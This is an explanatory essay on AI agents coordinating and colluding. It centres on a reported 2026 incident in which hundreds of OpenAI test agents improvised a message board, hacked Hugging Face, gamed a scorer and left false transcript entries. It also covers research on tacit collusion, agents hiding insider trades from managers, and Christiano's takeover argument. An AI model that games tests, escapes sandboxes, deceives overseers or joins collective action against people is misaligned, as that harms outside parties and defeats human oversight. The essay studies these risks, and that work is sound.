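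Cotra takes limited comfort from the fact that the agents were not trying to fool human investigators. She thinks they could easily have been much stealthier if they had been. That is a guess about agents with a different aim, but the methods these agents were developing would also have affected records that people read. Some of the transcripts that OpenAI gave METR contained false entries. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed had changed the logs that its graders or monitors see, though it and METR may be referring to different logs. METR adds that an agent had to set up the trick in plain view, so a careful reader could have noticed. Haldar proposes keeping the record somewhere the agent cannot write to, which would help no matter whom the agent wanted to fool.

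### Knowing that it was out of bounds

Alexander listed several mitigating factors, the first being that a hacking test suggests hacking. The agents may have thought that anything was allowed. If so, clearer instructions would solve the problem.

However, METR saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Each agent was instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. METR had its software check between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often described what they or others were doing as unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

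Newport doubts that such quotations reveal much. He cites research showing that models sometimes write plausible reasoning unrelated to how they reached their answer. He also notes that models were trained on many stories about AI running amok and may repeat them. These are good reasons not to take a striking sentence at face value. But in July, the reasoning often matched what the agents did next. For example, the agent that asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner dropped the idea when another agent objected. Science fiction might explain some of the dramatic wording, but it doesn't explain why that agent stopped.

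There is also evidence from another model, and it doesn't depend on written reasoning. Alexander describes an incident at Anthropic in which its model Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test it was taking. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words showed the model working out how to avoid detection. This shows that a model can register that it is breaking a rule and carry on. It doesn't prove the July agents did the same, but it makes METR's interpretation more plausible.

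If that interpretation is correct, teaching agents the rules won't be enough, because these agents already had that information and it rarely changed what they did.

### How much the missing safeguards explain

OpenAI had removed several protections for the test. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. The agents had only a light, generic system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) and lacked "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

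After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using the system prompt and harness from OpenAI's products could reduce this rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI attributes this result to ChatGPT's setup in one part of its report and to Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary.

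A hundredfold drop supports the view that the setup mattered a great deal, but it doesn't mean that a group attack becomes a hundred times less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of agents would break in under the test conditions and 0.05% under the production setup. Among 20,000 agents, that still leaves about ten. In July, a few agents made the key discoveries and hundreds of others used them. Under the production setup, most of those others would presumably have been less willing to join, so the attack might have stayed small. OpenAI's figure doesn't show whether it would have, because it measures a model's tendency to break in, not how an attack spreads through a group.

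OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has introduced since would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring system automatically reads agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. Before July, OpenAI had mostly used this kind of monitoring on its staff's coding agents, not on research tests. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI let the test continue after receiving one on 27 June. Its new rule is that staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

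Khlaaf's word "perfectly" seems too strong for the fixes OpenAI tried at the time. Less than two days after the rebuilt package store came online, agents got back onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw. But a sandbox with no connection to a shared store would have left the agents without their message board or this route to the internet. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked its research sandboxes from using the store, and later removed the store from them completely. It could have done so before the test, so the incident as it happened was probably preventable.

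Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Better isolation would also help mainly during tests. Many agents need internet access to do useful work, so a developer can't protect the public from them by cutting off that access.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages from other agents. The scale was unusual, but these conditions were not. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and faulty tasks are hard to avoid in large training runs. Researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. Häggström adds that Anthropic has disclosed three cases of its own in which a model under test reached the internet and hacked a third party, the earliest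 in April.

### How far to trust the evidence

OpenAI is the only source for the hundredfold drop and the claim about monitoring. METR agreed not to examine the company's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR also could not question the internal research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

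OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100, so some of the published evidence is paraphrased. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

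The larger problem is that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. When it summarised the malicious change labelled as diagnostics, it did not make clear that the change was deceptive. A second copy of the model then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since it had been approved on the message board.

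This bias matters most for the most comforting finding, that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because a charitable reader would miss evidence of deception. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression from their own work, which gives the finding some support, but neither search can rule out a few serious cases.

The evidence about motives is also weak. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers (an agent could have several motives). METR did not have time to check these labels closely. Even if a fair number are wrong, most of these agents still wanted information about the scorer, but the number who wanted to help their peers could easily be far from 21.

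### Which conditions the case supports

The incident best supports two of the six conditions for the strong form of the claim, that there are many capable agents and that they have a way to coordinate. Hundreds of agents broke into a real company's systems, coordinating through a channel that nobody had built for them. Agents replaced the first board within days of losing it, but OpenAI had erased it by accident. When OpenAI did try to stop them from communicating, on 20 July, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether a channel could survive a determined effort to close it.

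The incident supports only the weaker version of the claim about misaligned aims. The agents were willing to use forbidden means, including against outsiders, but they did so to pass a test. Some projects continued after the agents that started them were gone, but these also served the test. Nothing in the reports suggests that the agents had a goal they would have pursued in unrelated work.

The evidence that the agents shared a lasting aim is weaker than their generosity suggests. Nearly all of them ran the same model, and they all wanted to get past what they took to be the same scorer. One agent's success did not harm the others, and even among the agents that volunteered for sacrifices, most expected to lose little. The incident did not test whether cooperation would hold between different models, or when an agent could gain by betraying the rest.

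The agents only partly escaped OpenAI's control. They acted on other companies' computers, but they were still running on OpenAI's, in a test that the company had started and could stop. OpenAI knew the agents were running, though not what they were doing, so this was not a rogue deployment.

The incident provides almost no evidence about the last condition, enough power to prevail over people. Hugging Face shut the agents out within three days of their first breach, before learning who they were.

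## How separate AI systems coordinate, with messages and without

AI agents can coordinate through a channel their developer gave them, through one they improvise, or without exchanging messages. The July agents improvised their message board, but they probably learned the habit from the kind of teamwork OpenAI permits. Coordination without messages is harder to prevent because there is no channel to close.

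### From permitted messages to improvised ones

In a fraction of its training and testing tasks, OpenAI lets a model start a few helper agents that work on the same task and exchange information through an official tool. In most other tasks, OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated.

After the July attack, OpenAI searched its training records for agents that had communicated without the tool. It found rare cases in several models, and they often began by accident. An agent would write a note or file to a shared system, either as a memory aid or to test how the system worked. Another agent would find it, infer that others were present, and realise that they could collaborate there. In an invented example that OpenAI calls typical, an agent posts its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. If a swap like this helps an agent pass, the agent earns a reward, and training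 makes the behaviour more likely.

The first traces in the package store were just as unplanned. On 8 May, an agent that needed some online files tried to reach the internet through the store. The attempt failed but happened to leave a file behind. Four days later, a different agent left the note that started the first board, though it thought a reply was unlikely (its reasoning about the idea ended "but likely no").

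OpenAI's view that the habit grew out of teamwork training depends on how models generalise. A model rewarded for teamwork might learn to use the tool when it has one, or something broader, such as looking for other agents and working with them. Both lessons earn the same reward while the tool is there and lead to different behaviour only when it is missing. The system that kept picking up shields in places with no monsters had similarly learned too broad a lesson. This explanation is plausible but unproven. A direct test would be to train a similar model without the tool and see whether it still improvises.

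The explanation fits OpenAI's finding that only the more serious kind of unauthorised message became more common during training. The agents seem to have learned how messages could be useful, rather than just to send more of them.

The internal research model was also in training while the first board was in use. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the store in July, but anything the model had learned from using the board remained in its weights. That could explain why an agent with no knowledge of the first board started another the day after testing resumed. A developer that wipes a channel should therefore expect copies of the same model to look for a new one.

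This also happens outside package stores. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test.

### Meeting without a message

Copies of one model can coordinate without exchanging messages, because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. The economist Thomas Schelling described a human version of this coordination in 1960. Two strangers who want to meet in a city but can't contact each other might both go to the main railway station at noon. Other places would work as well, but the station stands out, and each stranger can expect the other to think of it. Economists call such an option a focal point, or Schelling point.

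A small game shows how much this can help. Two players each pick one of ten options without talking, and they win if they pick the same one. If both pick at random, they have a 1% chance (1/10 × 1/10) of meeting on any particular option, so they match 10% of the time. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that 10% is the best chance a player can guarantee, whatever the other player does.

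Suppose the players are two copies of a model, and each picks the same favourite 80% of the time. Both pick it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). They may also match on one of the other nine options, which adds at most 4 percentage points. The favourite doesn't have to be a good choice, as long as both copies share it.

Ballestero and colleagues played a similar game with 16 models and 301 people in November 2025. They asked twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some players were told only to give a valid answer, others to match an unseen partner's answer, and the rest to give a different answer from their partner's. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

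| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

The copies agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to. This agreement reflects similarity rather than coordination, since neither copy was taking the other into account. Instructing them to match raised agreement by 14 percentage points, and that increase is coordination. For example, when asked to name any positive number, the models answered 1 only about 6% of the time, but when they had to match, they answered 1 79% of the time.

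Trying to match didn't always help. One Claude model agreed with itself 89% of the time when it was answering normally and 79% when it was trying to match. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made little difference. They succeeded mostly because they were alike, and reasoning about each other contributed only a small part.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, also found that extra reasoning did not improve models' results on matching questions. They gave more than 20 models questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One model often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then fell back on the first option in a randomly ordered list. The models often did as well as people or better, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer could depend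 on subtle cultural cues.

Copies are much worse at choosing differently. When they had to differ, they still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Agents that need to split up, perhaps to search different places, therefore depend more on messages than agents that need to converge. In July, some agents teamed up with others that had the same task, which they called their "exact duplicates". Without a board, they would probably have repeated much of each other's work.

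### A forbidden swap on a wiki

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, tested whether copies would meet in this way to break a rule. They built a simplified version of the German wiki and had between 2 and 128 copies of a model take the same four-question quiz. The answers were random numbers, so no model could know them from training. Each copy had private notes with two of the four answers, and the rules forbade sharing answers or using another copy's.

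Anyone taking the quiz could edit the wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read a page only by typing its exact title. To get a missing answer, a copy had to guess the title under which another copy had posted it, without being told in the instructions that the other players were copies.

The researchers counted how often a copy without an answer responded correctly after reading the answer on another copy's page. Averaged over five models, this happened 17% of the time with two copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Nobody told the copies to collude, and a copy gained nothing by posting an answer. But the game prompted every copy in every round to write something or skip. That is a strong hint to post, so some copies may have posted because of the prompt rather than from any wish to help.

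Two copies of Gemma 3 27B chose the same page title 64% of the time, and two copies of Qwen3-8B did so 30% of the time. A copy of Gemma and a copy of Qwen matched 5% of the time. In mixed groups, copies mostly found answers from their own model, and the group colluded less than would be expected from the two models' separate results.

Larger groups collude more because a copy looking for an answer needs only one match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy with the answer has a 10% chance of having posted it under the title the searching copy tries. The search then succeeds 10% of the time with one such copy and 57% of the time with eight (1 − 0.9⁸). Tan and colleagues made a more detailed version of this calculation using only what they had seen in pairs, and it typically came within 2 percentage points of the real rate for groups of up to 16.

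In groups of 64 and 128, three of the five models colluded clearly more than predicted. Copies of Gemma were more likely to post an answer after reading a page with many notes from others. To test whether the page was the cause, the researchers showed pairs of copies a page from a 64-copy game, and the posting rate rose from 20% to 63%. The copies were therefore responding to what others had done, as well as being alike. One of the July agents reasoned similarly when it justified carrying on because its peers were "doing it".

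With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% to 93% across models. In a separate comparison of 14 models in groups of 16, the more capable models did not collude more. Removing the rule against sharing increased collusion in eight models, reduced it in two and made little difference in four. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule but did so 55% of the time without it, so its copies could find each other, but the rule stopped them. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever colluded with or without the rule.

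The Claude results suggest that training can produce models that keep to such a rule, at least in a short quiz with little at stake. The experiment doesn't show how Claude models would behave in groups of 128, because the researchers tested only fairly small open models in groups that large.

### Teams with a chance to collude

Companies also build teams of agents that are supposed to work together, and some members might form a clique. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated workplaces where agents schedule meetings, assign software jobs or transfer hospital patients. The agents on a team share one goal and discuss a plan, then each agent chooses its own actions. In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public one.

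The researchers measured what the agents said separately from what they did. A different AI model rated the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers also calculated whether the pair came closer to their best possible individual results than the other agents did to theirs.

When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, its advantage grew in 15 of the 19 models tested. The collusion rating rose by at least one point, also in 15 models. Without that instruction, the pair's advantage grew in 11 models, but the rating rose by at least one point in only two. They conclude that most models tend to collude unprompted.

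Those 11 models are weak evidence by themselves. Any increase above zero counted, so if the secret channel had no effect, about half the models would show an increase by chance. Nineteen coin tosses produce 11 or more heads about a third of the time, but 15 or more only about 1% of the time. The message that the researchers print as an example of unprompted collusion is harmless. One agent claims a job that suits it and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that the pair may have benefited from having an extra channel, whether or not it was secret.

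The audit also found that agents that planned in their messages to collude often chose ordinary actions instead, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Success depended partly on the agents' roles. In the hospital, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies usually got what they wanted, while groups made up only of departments often lacked the means. A developer who finds a plot in the messages therefore still has to check whether the agents carried it out. Harmless-looking logs can also conceal collusion, because models can hide messages in ordinary text.

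Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, found a larger effect in teams whose members misbehaved together. The agents managed a simulated investment portfolio and were not supposed to trade on a private tip they received about a merger. In some runs, a single agent did everything. In others, one agent gathered information, another recommended what to do, and a third made the trade and reported to management. Across seven models, single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams did so in 68.2%.

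The agents were not told to use the tip, hide it or collude, but in some runs, instructions to put profit first or to be ruthless encouraged this misconduct. The scenarios also added pressure, such as a threat to the organisation.

In 62.2% of all team runs, these teams made the trade, hid the reason in their report and kept lying when a manager asked directly. Single agents did the same in 31.0% of runs. Among those that made the trade, about 91% of teams and 88% of single agents hid the reason and kept lying about it. Working in a team made the forbidden trade much more likely but had little effect on the lying that followed. The comparison doesn't show why, because the teams differed from single agents in several ways at once. They discussed more, their members had narrower jobs, and the agent that made the trade had a colleague's recommendation to rely on.

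Sellers can collude on prices without discussing them. If two sellers compete repeatedly in the same market, each may learn that undercutting the other starts a price war and that keeping prices high pays better. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which AI systems arrive at prices above the competitive level even though nobody designed them to collude.

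*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes experiments in which pairs of language-model agents compete on price. When both agents used the same model and gave future profits a lot of weight, prices settled 22% above the competitive level with DeepSeek-R1 and 57% above it with a more recent closed model. Agents that cared mostly about immediate profit drove prices down, and differences between the two agents weakened the collusion. Nobody told the agents to collude, but colluding was profitable. This was also harder than the cooperation the July agents needed, since either seller could gain for a while by undercutting the other.

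### What coordination costs

An agent that reads and writes messages uses part of a limited budget that it could otherwise spend on its own task. OpenAI quotes an agent from July that considered researching a problem for a peer. The agent noted that the research would not help its own task but might help the group if someone had time to spare.

A team also isn't necessarily better than one agent with the same resources. Onyame and colleagues cite research in which single agents matched or beat teams on multi-step problems when both could write the same amount of reasoning. Some of what a large group achieves may therefore come from its computing power rather than cooperation. But extra computing power could not have replaced all the teamwork in July, because the experiment that revealed the scorer in operation needed other agents to receive the result.

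Whether a larger group helps also depends on how many agents have to agree. In the wiki quiz, one match was enough, so every extra copy made success more likely. Tan and colleagues mention another experiment in which larger groups did worse, because every agent had to choose the same target at the same time. If each copy picks the favourite 80% of the time, two copies both pick it 64% of the time, but ten copies all pick it 11% of the time.

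The July agents had the same difficulty. A useful discovery could spread from one agent to hundreds, but a HOLD worked only if every agent obeyed it, and often one didn't. Groups like this are likely to be much better at spreading a trick than at carrying out a plan that fails if one member doesn't follow it.

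## Why AI systems might pursue the same aim

Agents that can coordinate still need a reason to do so. Agents with different aims have to bargain, but agents can also share an aim without negotiating. They may have learned it in the same training, arrived at it because they face the same problem, or picked it up from each other. In July 2026 all three happened at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

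### The same training

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they all carry the effects of its training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives an example from the training of the models involved in the attack. An agent had to recreate a hidden program solely by feeding it inputs and comparing the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it reach the program, copied the program into its answer and earned a reward. Only one agent did this, but the reward adjusted the weights, and every later copy inherited the adjustment.

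OpenAI acted as if related models shared the problem. By 23 July it had shut down all work that used the family of internal research models. Two days later it stopped training and running any models derived from the one behind the attack.

The problem extended to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which 122 of the agents on the message board ran. One of these agents tested leaked Hugging Face credentials, another repeated the attack on a Hugging Face server, and two more took data from private datasets. But they were taking the same test as the other agents and could read the same messages, so their involvement shows that a second model would join the attack but doesn't show that it would have started it.

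Models from different developers may also share flaws, because developers train them in similar ways. OpenAI says reward hacking occurs in all of today's leading language models. But two systems with the same flaw don't necessarily have a common aim. Two students willing to cheat might help each other, but they would be rivals if only one of them could win the prize.

Shared training may also make it easier for agents to recognise that they share an aim. In the first message on the main board, an agent wrote little more than that a bug had "no consumer" and that it was looking for an idea. Other agents understood such messages at once. METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

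### Christiano's argument for simultaneous failure

In his workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano explains how a flaw shared by AI systems could lead to a joint takeover. Christiano helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback.

Christiano starts with a world in which AI systems already do most important work. They run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. Few people understand these fields in detail, so developers increasingly train systems by letting them act, measuring the outcome, and rewarding them if they like what they see. People also rely on AI systems to catch other systems that misbehave. Christiano doesn't think this is bad in itself, and he expects something like it even if things go well. But if all the systems in such a world wanted to take power from people, he thinks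 they would probably succeed.

An AI system that aims for good measured results can gain by corrupting the measurements. It might flatter the people who judge it, write code that fools their tests, falsify logs, or take over a server to hide its mistakes. If people notice, they will give it a low reward. The system may then learn to behave, or it may learn to misbehave only when nobody can correct it. Either would avoid the penalty, and Christiano doesn't know which one training would produce. Takeover is the extreme case of the second, because afterwards nobody could lower the reward.

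He also considers deceptive alignment, where a system has acquired some other aim, such as its own survival, and behaves well during training so that training doesn't change that aim.

According to the rest of the argument, a single system that turned on people would fail because other systems would oppose or report it. Even badly flawed systems therefore behave well as long as takeover is impossible. But if they all have the same flaw, they all have a reason to stop behaving well once a joint takeover becomes possible.

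Each AI system should join an effort against its developers only if it expects enough others to join. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup, which has two stable outcomes. In one, each system obeys because the others would punish it if it didn't. In the other, systems can revolt without being punished because those that would have punished them have joined the revolt.

A little algebra shows why beliefs matter so much here. Suppose that, compared with staying out, a system gains G by joining a takeover that succeeds and loses L by joining one that fails. If p is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when:

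p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

If the loss from failure is four times as large as the gain from success, the system needs to be more than 80% sure of success for joining to be worthwhile. But the chance of success depends on how many others join, so if all the systems come to believe that the rest will join, that belief can lead them all to do so.

Christiano describes several ways AI systems could go from obeying people to revolting. A war could make it harder for people to notice and respond to problems. A few systems could start to misbehave, which would make human control look weaker and encourage more to join. Systems could also tell each other that it was time to revolt. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems it would take to start the revolt.

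The attack on Hugging Face spread similarly once one agent had found a way in and another had confirmed it. The agents joined because the attack had begun to look useful, and there is no sign that fear of other AI systems had been holding them back. The events of July therefore show how fast a group can change course, but they don't show that flawed systems will behave well until they can win.

### Where the argument could break

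Christiano calls his conclusions speculative and gives them a likelihood of "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. He also says that some risk would remain if almost any part of his story were removed. That may be true of takeover in general, but simultaneous failure requires the shared flaw, because the systems that guard the others would have no reason to join without it.

Even small differences between systems can stop a revolt from spreading. Suppose the first of ten systems would revolt alone, the second would join once one other had, the third once two others had, and so on. All ten would end up revolting. But if the second system were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, only the first would revolt.

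Copies of one model lack these differences, so they are more likely to all wait or all act. Each would act only if it expected the others to act at the same moment, and to expect that, it would have to reason that they will decide as it does. Ballestero and colleagues found little sign of such reasoning in their matching game, where telling models that their partner was an identical copy hardly changed the results. More capable models might be better at it.

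The argument also assumes that the systems are patient. Christiano points out that a system satisfied with controlling its own reward for thirty seconds would do so at the first opportunity. People would then see strange local failures, which he thinks could be a great source of evidence. The July attack, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", was a failure of this kind. The agents broke into another company for the sake of a test score and discussed it where OpenAI's staff could have read it.

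Christiano worries about how developers respond to such warnings. The obvious response is to train systems not to do whatever they were caught doing. The systems might learn from this that misbehaviour is wrong, or only that small-scale misbehaviour doesn't work and they have "got to think really, truly big". In the second case, the warnings would stop but the flaw would remain. Developers therefore need to find out why a system misbehaved, and can't assume the flaw is fixed because the behaviour has stopped.

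Flawed systems could also misjudge when to try to take over. The July agents were wrong about something much simpler, whether the scorer would read their transcripts. Systems that tried too early would reveal their aim, though they might do a lot of damage first. More capable systems would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

Finally, people may never build the world that Christiano describes. He expects AI systems to end up in a position to take over unless people deliberately change how they use AI, so this part of the argument depends on human choices as well as on how the systems behave.

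### The same problem

Agents can also share an aim because they are stuck in the same situation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw the attack mainly as a security issue, but now attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents concluded that some of their tasks were impossible, and that this seems to have motivated them to cheat.

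The figures fit this explanation. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved (93/198 divided by 7/700).

Part of the gap may come from running time rather than motive. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, so a stuck agent has more time to find the board. One way to separate the two effects would be to give agents long tasks they can solve and count how many still end up on a board.

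Agents with an impossible task didn't all use the board, either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread them evenly across the tasks, at least 4,400 had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. Some of the others may have run out of budget before they found it.

OpenAI says most of the agents on the board already had the right flag but kept cheating together because they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. It calls this kind of reasoning "metagaming", which means working out how a test or training process operates in order to score well.

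The agents' common aim depended on a belief that was reasonable but wrong. Without that belief, each agent could have submitted its flag and stopped, leaving the group little to work on.

### Why agents joined the attack

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have more than one motive.

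| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or its code, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

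METR did not check these labels closely. GPT-5.6 Sol also picked a main motive for each agent. For about 60% of agents, it was to get information about the scorer, and for about 30% it was to get solutions or records of other attempts, though METR thinks these two motives are often hard to tell apart.

If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined to pass their own test. Three quarters did not cite an assignment, and about four fifths did not mention helping others. They seem to have joined more because they had the same problem than because they were following orders.

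Although each agent independently wanted to pass, many seem to have taken the plan to attack Hugging Face from others. By that hour, the board was already full of messages about it. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share. One agent, which later became a main coordinator, reasoned that even records of failed attempts might contain new ideas, and that it could "help broader ecosystem".

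### Goals that pass between agents

OpenAI identifies "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four patterns of misalignment behind the incident. The others are reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. Agents that adopt one another's goals could end up with a common aim even if they started with different ones.

In the clearest case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It went ahead after another agent posted the order "GO", although its instructions hadn't changed and that agent had no authority to change them.

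METR describes a less obvious case, in which an agent had access to credentials for a cloud service. The agent noted that nobody on the board had posted a HOLD or prohibited using the credentials outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. No other agent had told it to do this, but it had started to treat the board's rules as the ones it had to follow.

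METR says that agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. That would fit how OpenAI had trained the internal research model, since an agent working in a team should usually do what its teammates ask. The model may not have learned to check whether the other agent was really on its team.

Agents could also talk each other out of actions, as when one vetoed an email to a dataset's owner. Judging by its name, the agent that objected had also found the leaked Hugging Face credentials, so an agent that had done much to make the attack possible could still restrain another. A few agents with a stronger habit of objecting might have restrained many more, but their objections might also have been lost among the tens of thousands of messages agents posted in those few days.

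### Loyalty to other AI systems

Agents might also work together because they care what happens to other AI systems. In July, many agents helped others without any clear benefit to their own task. METR describes an agent that thought it might be unfair to keep a discovery from others that had their own tasks and deadlines. Another, which had a large budget to spare, wondered whether a peer's success would improve its own score and decided that helping would be altruistic either way.

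The agents may have had reasons other than loyalty to help each other. Training had rewarded teamwork, agents with large budgets could help without giving up much, and a general way to cheat would have benefited the helper too. The agents also pressured each other to run experiments that could end the run of whichever agent tried them. One told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". If this was loyalty, it was to the group's project and not to the agents in it. Protecting other agents is also not among the main reasons METR gives for why agents didn't report them to a person.

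Real loyalty between models would be more worrying than a shared aim of passing a test, because it wouldn't depend on the situation. A loyal model that monitors another might cover for it even when the monitor has nothing to gain.

Loyalty between models is also difficult to test for. Suppose a researcher asks a model to delete another model's weights, and it refuses. It may be protecting the other model, but it may also be reluctant to delete anything valuable, or be acting out the part of a loyal robot because the scenario resembles a story about one. To find out, the researcher could replace the weights with an ordinary database and remove wording that presents the other model as a friend or colleague. If the model still refuses to delete weights more often than databases, loyalty becomes a better explanation.

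### Why aims may diverge

Agents with identical weights can still make different choices. Most of the agents on the board ran the same model, but a small minority of the established agents stayed out of the attack. Each agent has its own task and history, which can lead it to a different decision. Even two copies in the same position can decide differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

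For Christiano's argument, though, it matters whether the agents that don't take part also resist. A flawed system behaves well because it expects others to stop it or report it, so a minority that only declines to join does little to deter the rest. OpenAI found some agents that tried to stop the transfer of private data, but METR found none that tried to alert a person.

Agents also have less reason to work together when their tasks differ. METR found that agents preferred work that would help with their own task, and a small fraction ignored the joint projects. So many agents joined the projects because a general way to cheat would have helped all of them. If OpenAI had graded the agents against each other, the same aim of passing could have made them compete.

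Both models in the July attack were OpenAI's, so it provides no evidence about models from different developers. A model trying to pass its own developer's test gains nothing directly when another company's model passes a different one. Training may also make some models averse to collusion but not others. In Tan and colleagues' wiki quiz, Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded when a rule forbade it, while several other models often did.

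### Passing aims and lasting ones

There is strong evidence that AI agents have shared a temporary aim. Hundreds of them worked together for days to beat the same test. There is no comparable evidence from July that they shared a lasting aim, such as gaining power over people.

Agents with a temporary aim may still seek power, because access and credentials are useful for almost anything. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 agents wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for whatever might be useful to the group. One of them noticed the change and wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." On 13 July, agents gained administrator rights over the package store, but METR is not sure whether or how they used them.

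This access can outlast the agents that obtained it. The agents that regained administrator rights on 19 July used keys that earlier agents, running a different model, had left behind. A series of agents, each working only on its own test, can therefore build up access that none of them planned to keep.

If copies of a model shared a lasting aim, they would pursue it across unrelated tasks, even when it helped with none of them. The closest evidence from OpenAI is that its models had been improvising message boards since at least May, in training as well as in tests. This habit has lasted, but it can serve whatever aim an agent has at the time.

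The desire for reward is harder to classify. An agent that wants to pass its current test has a short-lived aim. But if a model wants a high reward in every task, the aim returns each time, and lasting control over the scorers would always satisfy it. Christiano's argument depends on this kind of flaw. The July agents put most of their effort into fooling a scorer, but as far as the investigators could tell, they only wanted to fool it for the tasks they had, and none was trying to control how OpenAI would score its models in future.

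## Whether AI systems with different aims could trust each other

AI systems with different aims would need to strike a bargain before they could act together against people, and each would need some reason to expect the others to keep it. The July agents never faced this problem because they shared an aim. Systems from rival developers would face it, and successive models from one developer might too. Some researchers hope to exploit the problem by having AI systems monitor one another, while others expect capable systems to solve it.

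### Drexler's case and Yudkowsky's reply

Eric Drexler's argument concerns a group of AI systems that answer questions and may be far more capable than people. Some propose answers, and others search those answers for errors and deception. Drexler accepts that any of the systems might want to deceive its users. But a false answer gets through only if every critic that could expose it stays silent, and he thinks developers can make that very unlikely. He lists six conditions that make collusion hard:

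- Many systems have to take part.
- The plan fails if any of them breaks ranks.
- The systems differ in their training, aims and roles.
- They can exchange information only through a few controlled channels.
- Each makes single decisions, without a history of dealing with the others.
- They lack shared knowledge of their situation.

Developers have ordinary reasons to want most of this anyway. For example, a varied set of critics catches more mistakes, and a model that starts fresh on each problem gives more stable results.

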